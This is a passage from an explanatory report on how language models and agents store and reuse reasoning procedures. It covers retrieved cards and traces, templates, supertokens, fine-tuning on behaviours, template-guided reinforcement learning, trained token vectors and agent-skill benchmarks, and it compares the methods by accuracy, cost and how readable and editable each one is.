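Retrieving something similar can help a model even if the extraction step adds nothing. To separate the effects of retrieval and extraction, the researchers used the same 500 mathematics questions throughout and varied only what the model received with each one.

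| Material added to the prompt | Doubao | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 92.8% | 90.6% |
| Raw examples | 92.0% | 87.2% |
| Raw reasoning traces | 91.0% | 89.8% |
| Free-form summaries | 91.6% | 86.2% |
| Cards, library of 2,500 | 91.2% | 85.2% |
| Cards, library of 10,000 | 91.8% | 89.2% |
| Cards, library of 30,000 | 90.6% | 87.4% |
| Cards, library of 60,000 | 92.2% | 90.8% |
| Cards, library of 93,000 | 92.6% | 91.2% |

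Models scored lower with raw examples, raw traces, summaries or small card libraries than without help. With the full library, Doubao still got one fewer question right. GPT-OSS-120B got one more right with 60,000 cards and three more with 93,000. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. The harm from a small library is clearer, since GPT-OSS-120B got 27 fewer of 500 questions right with 2,500 cards.

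The likely reason is that the system always retrieves the closest card, even when none is close. With 2,500 cards, the closest will often concern a different kind of problem, and telling the model to ignore irrelevant cards does not fully prevent them from hurting its performance. A larger library makes a good match more likely, but results do not improve steadily with size, and both models did worse with 30,000 cards than with 10,000.

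The full library also came from the same collection as the test questions, which gave it an advantage. When the researchers built a library of 7,616 cards from other contest problems and tried five models on five recent competitions, accuracy improved in 13 of the 25 combinations and cost fell in 20. They also gave models mathematics cards for unrelated tasks, such as sorting news articles by subject. Accuracy changed little, but cost rose by an average of 76% for Doubao and 59% for GPT-OSS-120B. A threshold like the one in *Buffer of Thoughts*, which lets the system retrieve nothing, would avoid most of the added cost.

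Raw traces did much better in *RAG over Thinking Traces Can Improve Reasoning Tasks*, by Arabzadeh, Ma and colleagues (2026). (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means adding retrieved text to a prompt.) For each question from the 2025 and 2026 AIME exams, they searched about 59,000 traces by an older Gemini model and gave each test model the three closest results. Whole traces lowered GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy from 78.3% to 73.3%. When the researchers cut the same traces into 512-token pieces and retrieved those instead, accuracy rose to 85.0%.

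A small model also rewrote the traces in three ways: as a list of steps, as the central idea, and as a set of likely mistakes. For GPT-OSS-120B, the rewritten versions scored between 81.7% and 83.3%, slightly worse than traces that were only cut into pieces. For GPT-5, the likely mistakes scored highest, at 93.3%, compared with 91.7% for the pieces and 86.7% for no retrieval. The two exams have only 60 questions between them, so one question is worth 1.7 points.

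The two studies' results may differ partly because their questions differed in difficulty. Models already solved more than 90% of the 500 questions in the control experiment, so their accuracy could fall much further than it could rise. On AIME, models could also reach the output limit before finishing. Arabzadeh and colleagues show a problem on which Gemini 2.5 Flash, without help, broke off mid-sentence in all eight attempts. A hint that leads to a shorter solution can let the model finish.

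Rewriting all 59,000 traces cost at most $26.74 per version, or about a twentieth of a cent per trace. That excludes the cost of producing the traces, but a company that already has them could recover the extraction cost the first time a procedure saved a few hundred tokens. The $10 human review in the earlier break-even example would cost more than 20,000 times as much as rewriting one trace.

### Recombining and revising procedures

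A library can store separate steps and combine them differently for each problem. Ahmed, Khan and colleagues (2025) do this in *Retrieval-of-Thought*, starting from a public collection of 3,340 templates. Their program links each step to the next one in its template and to steps elsewhere with nearly the same meaning. For a new problem, it picks a starting step that resembles the question and follows the links, adding the best-scoring step each time, up to eight steps.

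A step's score is its similarity to the question, plus 1 if it comes next in the same template. Because similarity cannot exceed 1, the next step in the same template will almost always score highest, so the program will usually change templates only when it reaches the end of one. This makes the method less flexible than it first appears. When the program does change templates, nothing checks that the new steps follow from the old ones. STRIPS, by contrast, worked out the conditions for a whole sequence.

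Ahmed and colleagues tested putting the assembled template in the prompt and writing it into the beginning of the model's own reasoning, so that the model would continue from it. The second method saved far more tokens. The largest reduction in cost, 59%, came from the smallest of five Qwen3 models, but that model's accuracy fell from 42.5% to 15% on one contest and to zero on two of the three AIME exams. Larger models kept more of their accuracy on mathematics but saved less. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, four of the five models lost accuracy when the template was inside their reasoning, and the largest model's accuracy fell from 57.7% to 42.3%. With the template in the prompt, four of the five gained accuracy, but none saved more than 20% of its tokens.

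Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Meta-Reasoning*, use procedures to improve accuracy at a higher cost. In their method, Metacognitive Consolidation, one model plays three roles. The Reasoner proposes a solution, the Monitor looks for mistakes, and the Controller accepts the solution, patches it or orders a new attempt. After each batch of problems, the system selects those whose solutions the Controller accepted immediately or still rejected after the last permitted attempt. It summarises these cases as short lessons, then merges recent lessons into general advice for each role.

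The method does not use an answer key, so it counts any solution the Controller accepts as a success. If the Monitor and Controller miss an error on the first attempt, the system treats the faulty solution as one of its best examples.

One published lesson, for sequences in which each term depends on the previous four, is to compute the first few terms, look for a repeating cycle, and use it to find distant terms. It includes the warning "AVOID: Expanding the recurrence step-by-step up to huge n." The example problem is to find the sum of the 531st, 753rd and 975th terms of such a sequence. Without the lesson, GPT-4o-mini made an arithmetic mistake in the fifth term, guessed a cycle of 12, and answered 294. With the lesson, it found the correct cycle, 10, and the correct sum, 898.

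The lesson's description of its problem type mentions a sum of three distant terms in a sequence with alternating signs. This matches the question so closely that the lesson may well have come from the same question on an earlier pass, or from a near copy. If so, it is closer to a remembered solution than to a general procedure.

On 500 MATH questions, Metacognitive Consolidation raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 72.7% to 85.1% and its average output from 625 tokens to 1,631. Accuracy was 80.5% with the stored lessons but without the Monitor and Controller, which suggests that the lessons account for much of the gain.

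Few of these systems revise a procedure after storing it, but the one in *When Thoughts Meet Facts* (Jeong, Jung and colleagues, 2025) does. Its templates are for questions that require facts from several documents. One, called "Headquarters to Landmark", has the model identify a company, find its headquarters city, and recall famous buildings there. The system scores each template on the training questions for which the model used it. A second model then reads the failures of low-scoring templates and decides whether to keep, fix, extend or discard each one. It widened "Headquarters to Landmark" to include markets and cultural landmarks.

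On one set of questions, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 73.3 with the revised templates and 63.9 with the documents alone, on a 100-point measure of overlap with the correct answer. However, the scoring of templates can undervalue those that are rarely needed, because it adds up the results of all uses instead of averaging them. A template that works on its only use scores lower than one that works in five uses out of 20.

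Other researchers extract procedures from the records of AI agents, as Singh, Gautam and colleagues (2026) do in *Reason Wide, Not Deep*.

### What a reader of the trace sees

Didolkar and colleagues show a trace in which a model has to divide 10 by 2/3. The model cites *behavior_reciprocal* and adds that dividing by a fraction is the same as multiplying by its reciprocal. A reader can check that step without opening the handbook, because the trace includes the rule as well as its name.

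Traces become shortest when the model leaves out the rule it is using. For example, to find the sum S = 2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024, a model without a library might write out 2S = 4 + 8 + … + 2,048 and subtract S to get S = 2,048 − 2 = 2,046. A model with a library might write only "By the geometric series behaviour, the sum is 2,046." To check this shorter trace, the reader also needs the library entry and has to redo the calculation.

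If a handbook entry is false, a trace that cites it doesn't show where the reasoning went wrong. For example, a trace might read "By *behavior_mixtilinear_incircle_radius*, the radius is R/6." The model has applied the formula correctly, but the formula in the handbook is wrong. If the model had derived the radius itself, a careful reader could find the mistake in the derivation.

Even finding the entry can take some work. In the printed dice trace, the model writes the name of the inclusion–exclusion entry with a space where the handbook has an underscore, so a search for the exact name would miss it. The model also doesn't have to cite the entries it uses. It is given 40 entries for an AIME question, and any of them could influence the answer without appearing in the trace.

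A template can also change how carefully a model appears to check its work. Ahmed and colleagues print three solutions to a problem about two numbers, x and y, both greater than 1:

log_x(y^x) = log_y(x^(4y)) = 10

The problem is to find the product xy, which is 25. The model solved it in 920 tokens with a template inside its reasoning and in 6,022 tokens without one. With the template, it tested its answer with x = 5 and y = 5, noted that both are greater than 1, and declared the solution valid. But those values make the first logarithm 5 and the second 20, when both should be 10. Without the template, it tried the same values, saw that they failed, and spent a long time on the apparent contradiction before settling on 25. The algebra gives the right product in both cases, so the faulty check did not affect the answer. The short trace is much easier to read, but only the long one shows that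 x = y = 5 does not work.

Sometimes a reader who has both the procedure and the trace still can't connect them. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed all eight attempts at a problem about pairs of finite sets of whole numbers, then succeeded in seven of eight after Arabzadeh and colleagues gave it three retrieved notes about common mistakes. They print two of the notes in shortened form, one about proofs in set theory and the other about consecutive pairs in infinite sets. Neither contains the idea that solves the problem.

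## How can a procedure be built into the model itself?

A written procedure takes up room in the prompt every time a model uses it. Training can build the procedure into the model once, so that later prompts don't need to include it. Some training methods leave all the reasoning in readable text, while others store the procedure only as a list of numbers.

### Supertokens

Much of a reasoning trace consists of stock phrases. The word "verify" is easy to predict after "let us", but the model uses as much computation on it as on any other token. *Shorthand for Thought* represents such phrases as single tokens, called supertokens.

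Each model in the study first wrote traces for a large set of problems. A program then built new tokens from those traces by byte-pair encoding, the usual way of making a vocabulary, which repeatedly joins the most common pair of neighbouring tokens into a new token. Unlike ordinary tokens, these supertokens can run across a space. The researchers kept only phrases that fitted a few simple patterns, such as starting with a capital letter or a comma, and took the 250 most frequent. "Let's check" passed this filter, but "is the" and "in the" did not.

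A model has to be trained to use tokens added to its vocabulary, so the researchers put supertokens into the training traces and fine-tuned each model's first three layers and last layer on them. This took 4 to 12 hours on eight processors. When the model writes a supertoken, software turns it back into the full phrase, so the reader sees an ordinary trace.

To estimate the largest possible saving, the researchers used entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a token is. A token that is certain to come next has an entropy of 0 bits, and an even choice between two tokens has 1 bit. With a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, the maximum is 17.2 bits, which would mean that every token was equally likely. The formula is:

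largest saving = share of tokens inside stock phrases × (1 − average entropy of those tokens ÷ maximum entropy)

In traces by Alibaba's open model QwQ-32B, the 250 phrases made up 15.2% of all tokens. Their average entropy was about 1.06 bits, or 6% of the maximum, so the largest possible saving is 15.2% × 0.94 = 14.3%.

This estimate is generous. Tokens outside the stock phrases average only 1.27 bits, so by the same reasoning 93% of them would be redundant too, and the entropy term hardly separates stock phrases from the rest of the trace. Counting tokens gives a tighter limit. About 15 of every 100 tokens belong to stock phrases, and they form about 7 phrases. Each phrase still needs one token, so merging can save only about 8 tokens per 100.

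The measured saving was close to that. Across three models and five sets of mathematics problems, traces became 8.1% shorter on average, and answers took about 10.5% less time. Suppose a processor costs $3 an hour and training takes eight hours on eight of them, or $192. Shortening a 20,000-token trace by 8.1% saves 1,620 tokens, worth 1.6 cents at $10 per million, so the training pays for itself after about 12,000 traces. A person could read all 250 phrases in a few minutes.

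The new tokens did not always make traces shorter. On one set of olympiad problems, supertokens made up 11.4% of what DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B wrote, but its traces were only 0.1% shorter. Since each supertoken replaces at least two ordinary tokens, the model must have written at least 11% more text than before. The result was similar for Qwen3-30B-A3B, which was fine-tuned by training small add-ons to the model instead of whole layers. Supertokens made up about a tenth of its output, but its traces on AIME 2025 grew from about 19,500 tokens to 24,000.

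The researchers compared accuracy in 15 cases, one for each pairing of model and problem set. They counted a result as equivalent only if they could be confident that accuracy had changed by less than two percentage points in either direction. Three comparisons met this standard, eleven were inconclusive, and one showed a clear loss. Many of the inconclusive ones used the AIME exams, which have only 30 questions each.

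The clear drop in accuracy was for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B on 500 MATH questions, from 78.1% to 74.8%. The researchers do not establish a cause, but when they fine-tuned the same model on the same traces without supertokens, it scored 75.2%. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from the fine-tuning, not the new tokens.

Supertokens also mark the kind of step a model is taking. The researchers sorted them into types such as hedging ("maybe") and strategy shifts ("Let's try"), then compared right and wrong solutions. Models were about twice as likely to go from rereading the problem to expressing doubt in wrong solutions, and three times as likely to go from rereading it to a new approach in right ones. These are correlations, and a simple text search would find the same patterns in an ordinary trace.

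A supertoken is a procedure only in a limited sense. "Let us verify" introduces a check but contains no method for doing it, and about half of the 250 supertokens are connectives such as ", so" and ", which". Teaching a model a rule like inclusion–exclusion requires training that changes what it writes.

### Fine-tuning on traces that use behaviours

Didolkar and colleagues used their behaviours to make training data. R1-Llama-70B, the model that wrote their handbook, solved each problem in a public collection and extracted behaviours from its own trace. It then solved the same problem again with those behaviours in its prompt. The researchers fine-tuned smaller models, called students, on the questions and the second solutions. They never gave the students the behaviours in training or testing.

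They trained four student models this way and, for comparison, trained another copy of each on R1-Llama-70B's first solutions. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams, the students trained on behaviour-using solutions were more accurate at nearly every output limit from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens, and wrote less. The difference was especially clear for Qwen2.5-14B, whose accuracy rose steeply with the output limit after training on behaviour-using solutions but only modestly after training on the first solutions. Putting behaviours in a model's prompt had mostly saved tokens, whereas training on solutions that used them also improved accuracy.

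Better answers in the training data do not explain this result. Only 44.4% of the behaviour-using solutions agreed with the reference answers, barely more than the 42.7% of plain solutions that did. Some of the others may have been right answers in a different form, or solutions that reached the length limit before finishing. Even so, both groups of students learned largely from solutions with wrong final answers.

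Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights so that each token in the training text becomes more likely to follow the ones before it, whether or not the step it belongs to is correct. A solution that goes wrong near the end may contain dozens of sound steps, and the model learns those too. Mistakes scattered across unrelated problems seldom reinforce each other, while habits such as naming a rule before applying it or checking for double-counting recur throughout the training set. This is probably why a model can improve when trained on material that is mostly wrong.

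A recurring mistake is more dangerous. If 30 training solutions apply "add the cases" to events that can happen together, they all teach the student the same error, and nothing marks them as wrong. Didolkar and colleagues' set-up limited this risk because R1-Llama-70B saw only the behaviours from the problem it was solving, so a false behaviour could reach other problems only if the model wrote it again. A developer who used one shared handbook for all the training solutions would lose that protection. AIME scores might not reveal the damage, since a student could improve overall while learning a false formula for one kind of circle.

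The student's trace may also mislead a reader. The student might cite *behavior_reciprocal*, but it never saw the handbook and only learned to write the name. Correcting the handbook entry would not change how the student divides fractions.

The effect of training a student model can depend heavily on what its teacher sees. In one experiment in *The Missing Primitive* (2026), the student, Qwen3.5-9B, wrote its own solutions while a teacher with extra information guided its training. Before training, the student scored 38.46 on solving problems. Its score fell to 33.52 when the teacher saw the full reference solution, but rose to 43.96 when the teacher saw only the key mathematical idea. Training the student to write down the key idea instead of a solution raised the score only to 39.01. A short procedure may therefore be better training material than a worked solution, at least when the student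 still has to solve the problems itself.

*Rethinking Continual Experience Internalization for Self-Evolving LLM Agents* reports that most earlier work tested only one round of training on past experience. Over several rounds, existing methods led to a "progressive capability collapse" instead of steady improvement. General principles lasted better than lessons tied to single cases.

### Reinforcement learning with templates

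Fine-tuning on finished solutions teaches a model to imitate them. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems itself, its answers are checked, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. In GRPO, a widely used version, the model makes several attempts at each question, and the training signal comes from comparing them. If every attempt at a hard question fails, the comparison gives no signal and the model learns nothing from that question.

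Wu, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *TemplateRL*, used stored procedures to make success more likely. They started with 500 problems and five kinds of step: divide the problem into parts, reflect on the work so far, analyse the structure of the problem, take one small step, or reason through to the end. A search program tried different sequences of steps on each problem and scored each path:

score = 0.95 × reward − 0.05 × number of steps

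For example, a three-step path with a reward of 0.9 scores 0.855 − 0.15 = 0.705. A five-step path with a perfect reward of 1 scores slightly less, 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70. The program kept the best path for each problem and stored only its sequence of steps, without the mathematics. After merging identical sequences, it had 103 templates.

Wu, Liao and colleagues say these come from verified correct solutions, but their reward for a finished path is based on how much repeated attempts agree on the answer. A model that makes the same mistake every time would therefore receive the maximum reward.

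The templates contain very little that could be false. One of them, "divide, divide, reason to the end", came from three problems about factorising a polynomial and the areas of a triangle and a parallelogram. Such a template cannot contain specific knowledge, whether a wrong formula for the radius of a circle or the correct rule for overlapping events.

The system chooses templates using only the number of conditions a problem states. The model counts the conditions, and the system picks the templates whose original problems had the closest average count. For the distance between two points in space, the model counts two conditions, so the system prefers templates with averages of 1.8 and 2.1 to one with an average of 3.5. The model might also count two conditions in the dice problem, which would then get the same templates.

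During training, the model made 16 attempts at each question, eight with each of two templates. As an invented example, suppose an unguided attempt at a hard question succeeds 2% of the time. The chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is 1 − 0.98^16, or 28%. If one template lowers the success rate to 1% and the other raises it to 10%, the chance becomes 1 − 0.99^8 × 0.9^8, or 60%. A pair of templates can therefore give the model more successful attempts to learn from even if one of them lowers the success rate.

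The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model by current standards, after training on the same problems with and without templates.

| Problem set | GRPO alone | GRPO with templates |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (500 questions) | 76.2% | 83.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 16.7% | 33.3% |
| AMC | 55.0% | 77.5% |
| Minerva | 32.7% | 38.2% |
| OlympiadBench | 38.1% | 46.2% |

The 99% improvement that Wu, Liao and colleagues report on AIME amounts to 10 questions right out of 30 instead of 5. The gains on the larger sets are more reliable. Llama-3.2-3B's success rate in training fell from about 30% to almost nothing after 100 steps of ordinary GRPO, but stayed above 25% with templates.

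The variety of steps accounts for only part of the gain. The model averaged 49.3% on MATH, AIME and AMC with GRPO alone, 55.9% with templates that could contain just one kind of step, "reason to the end", and 64.7% with all five kinds. So more than two-fifths of the improvement came without any choice between strategies. The benefit is smaller for stronger models. Qwen3-32B averaged 85.0% on two hard sets after training with templates and 82.0% without, counting a question as solved if any of 16 attempts was right.

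Training with templates may make traces easier to follow. Wu, Liao and colleagues show two solutions to the same triangle problem, both ending in the correct answer. The model trained with ordinary GRPO wrote a jumble of languages, symbols and broken code before its answer. The model trained with templates wrote three numbered questions and answered them in turn. The researchers chose this single example, but it shows that training can damage readability even when it doesn't try to shorten the trace.

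The library of 103 templates remains readable and easy to edit after training, but training also changes the model's weights. Deleting a template stops the system from offering it again but does not remove the behavior the model learned while using it.

### Abstractions that models write for themselves

People chose *TemplateRL*'s five kinds of step in advance. Other researchers let models write the guidance in their own words. *Training LLMs to Discover Abstractions for Solving Reasoning Problems* uses short descriptions, called abstractions, that summarise what worked and what failed over several attempts. They include methods, facts and warnings. One warning, "avoid assuming a denominator is invertible without checking", applies to arithmetic with remainders, where some divisions are impossible.

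*Notes to Self* (Liu, Li and Dubrawski, 2026) compared abstractions that a model wrote about its own solutions with ones that a stronger model wrote. Both sets came from solutions to MATH training problems. The researchers either retrieved the abstractions when the model faced a new problem or added them to the prompts during reinforcement learning. Performance improved on mathematical and logical reasoning, and the self-written abstractions did as well as the stronger model's. The approach also carried over to other datasets and models.

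If that result holds generally, a developer can build a useful library without a stronger model, which matters most to companies whose models are already the strongest. But without a stronger teacher, a developer loses a possible check for missing conditions that the model itself overlooked. The two kinds of notes may contain different mistakes even with equal average accuracy.

Developers can also train the model that writes the notes and leave the model that uses them unchanged. In *Learning to Coach for Experiential Learning* (2026), one model attempts a problem and a second, the coach, reads the attempt and writes concise advice for the next one. Reinforcement learning rewards the coach when its advice leads to a better answer, while the first model's weights stay fixed. The trained coach did better than an untrained one, and its advice kept improving results over several rounds, after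 the untrained coach's advice had stopped helping. The coach's skill is hidden in its weights, but a person can read each piece of advice before anyone relies on it.

### Procedures stored as vectors

A model represents each token in its vocabulary as a vector, a list of numbers. *TokMem* (Wu, Hao and Mou, 2025) adds new tokens whose vectors stand for whole procedures. A supertoken expands into words, but these vectors have "no direct textual form" and get their meaning entirely from training.

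To create a special token, the researchers take examples of a task and place the token between each question and its answer. They then adjust the token's vector, keeping the rest of the model frozen, until the model tends to produce the right answer after reading the token. When a new question arrives, the model retrieves a procedure by predicting which special token should come next. For a task with several parts, it can write a special token, complete one part, and then write another token for the next part.

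A vector for overlapping events might be trained on a few hundred solved probability questions. If all of them involved separate events, such as rolling a total of 2 or 12 with two dice, the vector would steer the model towards adding the cases without checking for overlap. To find the missing condition, a reviewer would have to look at the training questions or test the vector on dice problems where the cases overlap, because inspecting the vector wouldn't reveal it.

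Wu, Hao and Mou trained special tokens for 1,000 language tasks, using 500 examples per task, and scored answers by how closely their wording matched a reference answer. With Llama 3.1 8B, the tokens scored 64.8 out of 100, compared with 61.6 for conventional fine-tuning and 42.6 for retrieving written examples. Fine-tuning scored lower partly because the model forgot earlier tasks as it learned new ones. The model chose the correct token 97.5% of the time, compared with 79.7% for a system that searched for examples by similarity of meaning. Both were nearly perfect when there were only 10 tasks to choose from.

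In a second test, models had to call several software tools in sequence, with a separate token for each of 50 tools. With these tokens, Llama 3.1 8B scored 99.1 for choosing the right tools and 89.3 for giving them the right inputs, slightly better than fine-tuning at 98.1 and 87.6. The tokens contained about 200,000 numbers, or roughly 4,000 per tool, while fine-tuning changed 3.4 million. The model first needed a short period of ordinary fine-tuning on other tools to learn how to use special tokens in sequence. Without it, the token scores were 82.8 and 62.8.

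Both tests used narrow tasks with known outputs, and the procedures came from examples prepared in advance. The tests do not show that a single vector could hold a method that a model worked out in a long reasoning trace.

Adding a vector can also make an older procedure fall out of use, even though nobody has changed it. Newly trained vectors tend to have larger numbers, which makes the model more likely to choose them. The researchers reduce this effect by scaling each new vector to the average size of the old ones. A new entry in a written library can similarly push an old one out of the search results, but a person can at least compare the two texts.

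A few vectors can hold a lot of information. In a further experiment, the researchers trained five vectors to reproduce 1,024 tokens of recently written fan fiction. The model's perplexity, a measure of its uncertainty about each next token, fell to 1.03, where 1 would mean perfect prediction. Someone who downloads a few vectors labelled "format the report" therefore cannot easily tell what else they contain.

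### Reasoning without words

TokMem hides the procedure but leaves the model's answer in words. Earlier systems put the reasoning itself into vectors, an approach called latent reasoning. Coconut, by Shibo Hao and colleagues, feeds the model's internal state straight back in as the next input instead of turning each intermediate result into a word. Token Assorted, by DiJia Su and colleagues (2025), replaces the opening steps of a trace with codes the model has learned to use and leaves the later steps in text. According to *Shorthand for Thought*, both methods shorten reasoning a great deal, but they vary in their effect on accuracy, require special training, and make the reasoning uninterpretable.

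Coconut also undermines Korbak and colleagues' argument that long chains of dependent steps must pass through the text, because a model that feeds its internal state back in as input can pass the steps through that state instead.

Many later compression methods kept the reasoning in text but shortened it. *Shorthand for Thought* compares these methods and lists token reductions of 20% to 73%, mostly with little reported loss of accuracy. However, most of the tests used problems with short solutions. When the developers of two rival methods tested TokenSkip, one of these methods, on longer traces, it lost more than 20 percentage points of accuracy at a similar level of compression. Cutting text also leaves gaps that a reader has to fill, which supertokens avoid.

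### Comparing the ways of storing a procedure

*From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of memory in AI agents, distinguishes three levels of stored experience. Rules in ordinary language keep some of the original reasoning, modular skeletons keep only the steps to carry out, and weights keep neither in readable form. Special tokens don't fit neatly into that order. Supertokens are as readable as text and TokMem vectors are as unreadable as weights, but a person can see when the model used either.

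| Form | Can a person read it? | See when the model used it? | Edit it? | Delete it? | Test it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written text | Yes | Only if the trace cites it | Yes | Yes | Yes, by running the model with and without it |
| Code | Yes, with some programming knowledge | Yes, if the system logs each run | Yes | Yes | Yes, without a model |
| Special token for a phrase (supertoken) | Yes | Yes | Only by retraining | Probably, by blocking the token | There is no method to test |
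| Special token with a trained vector (TokMem) | No | Yes, but only which token | Only by retraining the vector | Yes | Yes, by inserting the token and checking the answers |
| Weights | No | No | Only by retraining the model | Only by retraining or returning to an earlier version | No |

Code is the easiest to test. A script that lists all 36 throws of two dice gives the same result every time, and a tester can check it against a hand count. A model may misread or ignore a written rule, so a tester needs many runs to separate the rule's effect from the model's normal variation. But testing code does not show whether the model will run it on the right problems.

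With TokMem, the output shows which procedure the model chose and when, but the reader cannot look up its contents. Deleting a TokMem vector leaves the rest of the model unchanged, although the model may then apply a similar but unsuitable procedure to questions that used the deleted one. Removing a procedure from the weights is much harder. A developer can compare the model before and after a round of training, but the differences include everything the training changed, not just the procedure. Going back to the earlier version removes the faulty rule but also discards useful behavior learned in the same round.

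## How well do procedures written by models work?

Procedures that models extract from traces of successful work help agents, although the gains on new tasks are small. Procedures that a model writes from its own knowledge, without trying the task, have not improved results on average and have sometimes made them worse. Procedures that people have selected and checked help much more, at least on tasks chosen to suit those procedures.

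### What an agent skill is

Most of this evidence concerns agent skills, a file format that Anthropic described in October 2025. According to *SkillBuffBench* (2026), every major agent product now supports it.

A skill is a folder containing a SKILL.md file, which has the skill's name, a short description that serves as its trigger, and its instructions. The folder can also contain scripts, templates and reference documents.

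*An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents load skills in stages. At first the agent sees only each skill's name and description. If it judges a skill relevant, it loads the instructions, and it opens the other files only when it needs them. An agent can therefore have many skills installed without filling its context window, but it has to choose among them using only a sentence or two about each.

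The harness, the program that connects a model to files and tools, loads the skills. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI are harnesses. The same model can do better or worse with the same skills depending on the harness.

### SkillsBench

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, compared agents with and without skills on 84 tasks from 11 fields. Most of the tasks would take a human specialist more than an hour, and a program decided whether each result passed. The first version, from February 2026, covered seven combinations of model and harness and three conditions:

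- No skills: the agent received only the task.
- Curated skills: the agent also had skills that contributors had supplied and reviewers had checked.
- Self-generated skills: the agent had to write down relevant procedures before starting. Five of the seven combinations could do this.

Curated skills raised the average pass rate from 24.3% to 40.6%, a gain of 16.2 points before rounding. The gain varied widely by field. The pass rate rose from 34.4% to 38.9% in software engineering, from 1.0% to 42.9% in manufacturing, and from 34.2% to 86.1% in healthcare. The researchers attribute this to models having learned a great deal about programming from their training text and much less about, say, reconciling clinical data from different sources. On 16 of the 84 tasks, agents did worse with curated skills than without them. Self-generated skills lowered the average from 22.3% to 21.0% in the five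 combinations that used them.

A later version of *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) expanded the test to 18 combinations, with newer models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and 87 tasks regrouped into eight fields. Curated skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, or 16.6 points. Every combination improved, with gains ranging from 4.1 points (Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite) to 25.7 (GLM 5.1). The gain in software engineering was 11.6 points. The average gains in the two versions are close partly by luck, because the tasks are not the same. According to *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026), tasks have been added, removed and changed between releases of the benchmark, so scores from different releases are not directly comparable.

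Thirteen of the 87 tasks had lower pass rates with skills, but the evidence of harm is thin. Each task had 54 runs per condition (18 combinations, three attempts each), and the largest drop, 7.4 percentage points, amounts to four runs, which could easily be chance. The largest gains are too large to be chance. On one computing task, 1 of 54 runs passed without skills and 51 passed with them.

The average gain is probably larger than most users would get. Reviewers accepted 87 of 400 submissions. They rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and told contributors that a task should be significantly easier with skills. The benchmark's skills were also unusually good. Li and colleagues scored skills for completeness, clarity, specificity and examples, and those in the benchmark averaged 10.1 out of 12, compared with 6.2 for public skills.

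Some curated skills also come close to giving the solution, even though the benchmark's rules forbid it. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which an agent must find which American river stations flooded and on how many days. The task's three skills explain how to download the water levels, where to find each station's flood threshold, and how to count the days above it, which leaves the agent little to work out.

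In the later version, the longest, most comprehensive skills added only 0.7 points, compared with 21.5 for skills of standard length and 19.0 for compact ones. This matters for anyone who judges a skill by how much it covers, because public libraries are full of procedures whose writers had every reason to add more.

### Skills written without a trace

In the February version, the model wrote its skills in the same session in which it solved the task. These procedures were often too vague to help, such as an instruction to use pandas, a standard data-processing library, with no detail on how. In specialised fields such as manufacturing and finance, the model often failed to identify when a task needed specialist knowledge.

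The later version used separate agents to write the skills and attempt the task. The first agent, equipped with Anthropic's skill for writing skills, read the task, explored the computer it would run on and wrote skills, under instructions not to solve the task. A fresh agent then attempted the task with only those skills. The test covered Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each in its maker's harness. Their pass rates were 8.1, 11.3 and 11.5 points lower, respectively, than without skills. Curated skills raised pass rates for the same three combinations by 18.2 to 24.8 points.

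Part of that fall has little to do with the quality of the writing. Li and colleagues attribute the fall to agents that never opened the new skills, writing sessions that interfered with the solving sessions, and skills that were confidently wrong. In the runs with Claude, both sessions shared a file system, so the second agent could find whatever the first had left behind.

Neither version tested extraction. The model had no record of an attempt to learn from, so it could write down only its existing knowledge, which the agent that received the skill usually shared because it was the same model. A trace contains the results of the model's attempts, such as which command failed on that computer or which format a checker rejected. Testing whether a model can turn those results into a useful procedure requires different experiments.

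### Skills extracted from agents' traces

In *Demystifying Agent Skills*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave the extracting model five traces for each skill and varied how many of the five were successful. They tested the skills on SkillsBench and on two collections of command-line tasks, Terminal-Bench 2 and Terminal-Bench-Pro. The table shows pass rates for GPT-5.3-Codex in Codex and for Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI.

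| Model and task set | No skill | Five successes | Three successes, two failures | Five failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, Terminal-Bench 2 | 59.4% | 75.5% | 78.1% | 51.6% |
| GPT, SkillsBench | 50.8% | 72.5% | 62.5% | 45.0% |
| GPT, Terminal-Bench-Pro | 53.9% | 74.5% | 73.3% | 43.0% |
| Gemini, Terminal-Bench 2 | 50.0% | 79.2% | 74.6% | 47.7% |
| Gemini, SkillsBench | 47.6% | 74.3% | 66.7% | 41.0% |
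| Gemini, Terminal-Bench-Pro | 56.2% | 66.9% | 54.6% | 46.2% |

In all six rows, skills extracted from five successes did better than no skill, and skills extracted from five failures did worse. The same extraction method can therefore help or harm, depending on its input.

The extracting model also needed to be told which traces had succeeded. With three successful traces and two failed ones, Gemini passed 74.6% of Terminal-Bench 2 runs when the extracting model saw the outcomes and 40.0% when it did not. Gemini scored higher than 40.0% with no skill. Hiding the outcomes made little difference when all five traces had succeeded.

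The researchers seem to have tested each skill on the task its traces came from, so these gains probably overstate the value for new work. Still, they show what a trace can contribute. When Jiang and colleagues classified how skills affected a run, 65.7% of cases involved a usable sequence of steps or checks and only 4.5% involved a missing fact. Software environment setup failed in 5.3% of runs without skills and 0.2% of runs with them.

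Agents did 6 points better on average with a skill made from cleaned-up traces than with the traces themselves, partly because long traces led agents to spend time on approaches that had already failed. They ran out of time in 10.6% of runs with the traces and 4.4% with skills.

A company that wants to extract procedures from its agents' everyday work often doesn't know which traces succeeded, because customers seldom report back and privacy rules may prevent staff from reading the records. *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (Kang, Mikolajczyk and colleagues, October 2026) studied this problem and tested every skill on tasks that weren't used to create it.

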